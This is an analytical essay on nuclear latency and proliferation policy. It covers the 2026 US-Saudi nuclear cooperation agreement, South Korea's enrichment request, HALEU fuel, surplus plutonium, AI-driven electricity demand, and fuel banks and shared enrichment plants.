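A government can get close to having a bomb without leaving the NPT or turning away inspectors. The treaty lets members enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, provided the material stays in peaceful use and under safeguards. A country that builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant gains nuclear latency, the means to make fissile material.

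All nine nuclear-armed states have made fissile material. Among other countries, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil run enrichment plants, Argentina has a small pilot plant, and Iran had three working plants before the strikes of June 2025. Fewer countries reprocess spent fuel. *Pits for AI?* (Alves Lozano, 2025) counts only France and Russia as running commercial-scale reprocessing plants; Britain stopped in 2022. Several nuclear-armed states separate plutonium on a smaller scale, and Japan has been building a large plant at Rokkasho since 1993.

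### Saudi Arabia and an American enrichment plant

Saudi Arabia could join the list with American help. In July 2026 the two countries' energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of American law that governs such deals. According to the Arms Control Association's (2026) analysis of the text, the two governments will first spend two years studying enrichment in the kingdom. If they then agree in writing, a plant there could enrich uranium to 5%, the usual level for power reactors, and to as much as 20% after a second study. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

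American companies might build and run the plant as a "black box", so that Saudi staff never see the machines. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would work for long. Information could leak during the study, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details, and the government could seize the plant if relations broke down. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that even if the study is negative, Saudi Arabia could enrich by itself or with another partner after ten years.

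The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. The agreement does add inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors would gain no right to visit undeclared sites, or a centrifuge workshop that holds no uranium. Iraq used much the same gap before 1991. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has advised its members to export enrichment technology only to countries with the protocol or a comparable regional arrangement. In a November 2026 brief, the Arms Control Association urges senators to reject the deal, warning that a US exception for a friendly country may lead other suppliers to do the same.

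The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) defends the agreement, promising "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise sell the technology with fewer conditions, although neither has done so yet. They could also point out that Saudi Arabia already has a treaty right to enrich, and that without a deal the United States would have less say in how it does so.

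But that right is worth little to a country that can't build a plant. Saudi Arabia has a finished research reactor with no fuel in it, no power reactors, and uranium deposits that would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. The engineer's argument applies best to this kind of state. An American plant would let Saudi Arabia skip most of the difficulty, so the physical barrier has held partly because countries that solved the problem long ago have chosen not to supply one.

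The deal may still fall through. President Trump has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in the text. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported on 1 December that the Senate would vote within days on blocking the deal, but that the attempt was unlikely to succeed. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expects the agreement to take effect later in December, though the newly elected Congress could make it hard to carry out.

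### South Korea asks for the same

South Korea has a far larger nuclear industry and has wanted these rights for longer. In negotiating its 2015 agreement with the United States, it asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess but did not get it, according to Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. The agreement does leave a route to enrichment below 20% if a joint commission approves. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reported that formal talks began in June 2026 to carry out what the two presidents had agreed in October 2025. By mid-July the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving far more slowly than expected, according to the South Korean news site Newspim.

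The Saudi deal gave Seoul a new argument. Within days, the Korea Times complained in *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) that Washington was being inconsistent, and Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*, described South Korea as seeking the same right. The request is at least a decade old, so the Saudi deal can't have caused it, but the deal makes a refusal harder to justify. The United Arab Emirates could be next. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but the agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones.

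South Korea has the Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors would see much more there than in Saudi Arabia. But South Korea's dependence on imported fuel is one reason leaving the NPT would be so damaging to it, and enriching its own uranium would reduce that damage.

### Lasers, richer fuel and surplus plutonium

Nearly all enrichment today uses centrifuges. Global Laser Enrichment, a company owned by Silex of Australia and Cameco of Canada, has applied for a licence to build a commercial plant in Kentucky that would use lasers instead. In 2010 the American Physical Society, worried that such plants could be smaller and harder to detect, asked the US nuclear regulator to weigh the risk of proliferation before licensing them. Many countries have experimented with laser enrichment since the 1970s without building a commercial plant, so the engineering is probably hard. A profitable plant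 in Kentucky would at least show other governments that laser enrichment can work commercially.

Many of the small reactors that companies are now designing need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and just under 20%, more than the fuel in existing power reactors. Alves Lozano quotes a US Energy Department estimate that demand could reach about 50 tonnes a year by 2035, and names a Russian company as the only commercial supplier. The United States is trying to build its own supply, partly because its ban on Russian reactor fuel takes full effect in 2028. Park (2026) reports in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* that an American official said about $3 billion had gone into enrichment capacity.

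More enrichment in the United States does not create another latent state, because the United States already has nuclear weapons. It might help limit the spread of enrichment if foreign customers could then buy fuel instead of enriching their own uranium. The greater concern is where the more highly enriched fuel goes afterwards.

The American government also wants companies to use surplus weapons plutonium as reactor fuel. In 2025 it cancelled the programme to dilute and bury the material, and it then invited reactor developers to apply for roughly 20 tonnes. Alves Lozano likes the idea and suggests using plutonium fuel in the reactors that would power data centres. But the essay's cost comparison is hard to believe, because it uses a price of $3 million a kilogram for HALEU. At that price, the 50 tonnes expected for 2035 would cost $150 billion.

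The better argument for plutonium fuel is that a reactor uses up part of the plutonium and leaves the rest inside used fuel, which is hard to steal because it is dangerously radioactive. But first somebody has to move the plutonium out of a government store, turn it into fuel at a factory and ship the fuel to a reactor. The factory would handle the plutonium as a powder, the form in which small losses are hardest to notice. Other countries also watch American reprocessing policy. Since the 1970s, the United States has discouraged them from using plutonium as fuel partly by not doing so itself.

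### How much of this is due to AI's electricity demand

AI companies want large amounts of electricity soon, and several have turned to nuclear power. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, cites a forecast that data centres will need 160% more power by 2030. Guerra and Khlaaf estimate that AI companies want an additional 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor produces up to one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so even the low figure would have required at least five large reactors within about three years of the report. Small reactors are not ready to fill the gap. Guerra and Khlaaf count 62 designs still in development and five reactors in operation.

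They fear that governments will try to close the gap by weakening regulation. They also object to companies using language models to draft licensing documents, because the models would need access to sensitive nuclear data. Khlaaf objects to testing AI models that have no nuclear secrets to reveal, but that objection might not apply to a model built for licensing work.

*Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026), a memo from Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that promotes electricity supply in poorer countries, calls fears of weapons and radiological attacks "highly overstated". But it does attribute the rise in American electricity demand largely to AI data centres.

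AI's role is less clear outside the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would account for about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. Saudi Arabia approved its plan for reactors and possible fuel production in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and had been negotiating with Washington for more than a decade. The U.S. Department of Energy justified the deal with Saudi Arabia by citing exports, jobs and Saudi energy needs, and did not mention data centres. South Korea's request also predates the AI boom.

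AI's demand for electricity is therefore probably speeding up work on small reactors and their more highly enriched fuel, mostly in the United States, but it explains little about why more countries want enrichment plants. It could become a bigger reason if American companies export many of these reactors.

### The dispute over fuel just under 20%

The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. Inspectors check uranium below that level far less often, and the convention on physical protection requires less security for it. Reactor designers can therefore make fuel last longer by enriching it to just under 20%, without having to meet the strictest rules.

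In a 2024 article in *Science*, R. Scott Kemp, whose history of centrifuge programmes was cited earlier, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and three colleagues argue that the rules treat this fuel as less dangerous than it is, and that the upper part of the range is a direct weapons concern. This mattered less when the main users were research reactors, which need little fuel, but power reactors would need far more. Kemp and his colleagues want governments either to keep power-reactor fuel at a lower enrichment or to guard the more enriched kind much more strictly. One of the five, Richard Garwin, worked out the design of the first hydrogen bomb, so the article draws on expert knowledge of weapons.

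A 2023 US National Academies report on advanced reactors gave a milder warning. It found that wider use of the fuel could increase the risks of proliferation and theft, because it would be more attractive than ordinary fuel and more sites would hold it.

Energy for Growth Hub replies that the risk depends on who enriches the uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, and nearly every country new to nuclear power will import its fuel, so it would still need its own enrichment plant to turn that fuel into weapons material. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every reactor is a step towards a bomb, but it doesn't address the objection in *Science* that the fuel may be dangerous without further enrichment.

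The memo also relies on a very favorable view of the institutions. It claims that violations by Iran and North Korea were "immediately caught and sanctioned", yet the Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for more than three years after the country announced its withdrawal. It also expresses doubt that any supplier would export enrichment technology that the rules forbid, but six months after the memo appeared, the United States signed an agreement that could lead to an export against the suppliers' guidelines.

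Outsiders can't fully settle the technical question because the necessary calculations are classified. Guarding the fuel too strictly would be the smaller mistake, since it would make the fuel somewhat more expensive, while a rule that proved too lax would be hard to correct after reactors in a dozen countries had been designed around it.

### What a new plant changes if every treaty holds

Suppose that no country leaves the NPT, inspectors make every visit on time, and Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant that its own engineers can run. Someone who rated nuclear risk low because almost no one can enrich uranium would have to revise that rating for Saudi Arabia, even though no institution had failed, because the rating relied on the difficulty of building a plant and Saudi Arabia would already have one.

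The weapons projects that succeeded after 1970 took about 17 years on average, while the IAEA assumes that a prepared government with low-enriched uranium would need only three to twelve months. At the invented 10% yearly risk of discovery used earlier, a 17-year programme has a 17% chance of staying unnoticed. Keeping that chance at 17% for a one-year programme would require an 83% chance of detection within the year, or about 14% each month. Inspectors may well manage this at a declared plant that they visit often. But they could no longer rely on technical difficulty to slow a programme down, and other governments would have months instead of years to respond.

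A black-box plant would keep part of the barrier, because Saudi engineers could not easily run it alone or copy it. That protection lasts only as long as Americans control the plant. AI could matter more here than at an ordinary plant if it helped Saudi engineers understand technology the owners had tried to hide from them.

Thieves gain much less from an ordinary enrichment plant, since uranium at 5% is no use to a group that can't enrich it further. They would gain from reprocessing and plutonium fuel and, if Kemp, Lyman and their colleagues are right, perhaps from the more highly enriched uranium fuel. As Bunn argued, the number of sites and the security of the weakest one matter more than the total amount of material. As an invented example, if each site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious theft every year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 2% with 20 sites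 and 18% with 200. In practice, badly guarded sites would account for most of the risk.

Energy for Growth Hub imagines the militant group Boko Haram seizing a small reactor in Nigeria and being unable to open the core without receiving a fatal dose of radiation. This is convincing for an operating reactor. Fresh fuel in transit to the reactor lacks that protection, and more than half of the recorded thefts of radioactive material happened during transport.

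Inspectors would have more places to watch with about the same money. If they had to divide the 69 measurements from the earlier example between two stores of 100 containers, and two containers in one store were empty, their chance of finding at least one of them would fall from 91% to about 57%. The Saudi agreement would add to the IAEA's work, because the agency would have to carry out the extra inspections that Washington negotiated. A country that builds a plant could pay for its own inspections, which would solve the funding problem, but the IAEA's members have never made that a general rule.

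### Whether latency leads to weapons

The historical record is fairly reassuring. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a list of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants and found that about thirty countries had built at least one by 2012, often only a small one. Ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so roughly two thirds of the countries that built a plant did not build a bomb.

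Even the remaining third overstates the effect, because most of those ten built their plants to get a bomb. India and South Africa are better examples of latency coming first. India opened a reprocessing plant in the 1960s and carried out its first test in 1974. South Africa announced its enrichment project as peaceful in 1970 and decided on weapons later that decade. The plants made both decisions easy to carry out but don't fully explain them, because the outside threat to each country had also grown in the meantime.

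Foreign help may be a worse sign than latency in general. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if another state had helped them with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. In most of his cases, a government helped a friend get a bomb, as France helped Israel, so his finding may be a poor guide to an American plant under inspection. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, found that ordinary nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they make a country easier to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions. His finding is about building reactors, which is safer than building an enrichment plant.

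A government may also want latency for its own sake. Fuhrmann argues in *Influence Without Arms* that the mere ability to build a bomb can deter enemies and give a country more influence in negotiations. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* that this bargaining works best with a moderate capacity, because a country needs enough to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but not so much that others doubt its promise to stop. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more doubtful about the benefits and stress that latency can also attract sanctions and threats.

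If Fuhrmann or Volpe is right, more countries will seek enrichment or reprocessing plants without wanting weapons, and most will probably never build a weapon. The risk is that some could come to want one if their circumstances change. If South Korea lost faith in American protection today, it would need years to build a weapon. With a large enrichment plant it might need months, which would give its allies much less time to dissuade it and its neighbours more reason to strike early.

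### Fuel banks and shared plants

Countries often justify an enrichment plant by saying that foreign suppliers might cut them off. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to address that worry. Since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. The uranium is available to any member that loses its supply for political reasons and is complying with IAEA inspections. Donors paid for the bank, including Warren Buffett, who pledged $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

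The bank has had little effect on who wants to enrich. Few countries need a reserve because the commercial market already works well, and the bank's uranium is enriched to less than 5%, too low for many of the new small reactors. A larger bank with richer fuel could supply those reactors, but it would also create another store of the material that Kemp and Lyman worry about. It would not satisfy a government that wants its own enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia's energy minister has said the kingdom wants to make nuclear fuel for export as well as for its own use. Guaranteed deliveries also would not help a country that wants influence or a head start.

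Sharing an enrichment plant can restrain its owners, but it does not stop the technology from leaking or guarantee each owner a supply of fuel. Urenco has had British, Dutch and German owners since the 1970s, and no partner can easily use its plants for weapons without the others noticing. But A.Q. Khan took his centrifuge plans from Urenco's programme. Iran once bought a stake in a French-led enrichment company and never received any uranium from it, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since to argue for enrichment at home.

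A plant's location matters more than its ownership. A Saudi stake in a plant in the United States or Europe would give the kingdom income and a guaranteed supply without nuclear latency, and it could not seize the machines in a crisis. A shared plant on Saudi soil would let outsiders watch the work constantly, but that would be of little use once the government told the foreign staff to leave.
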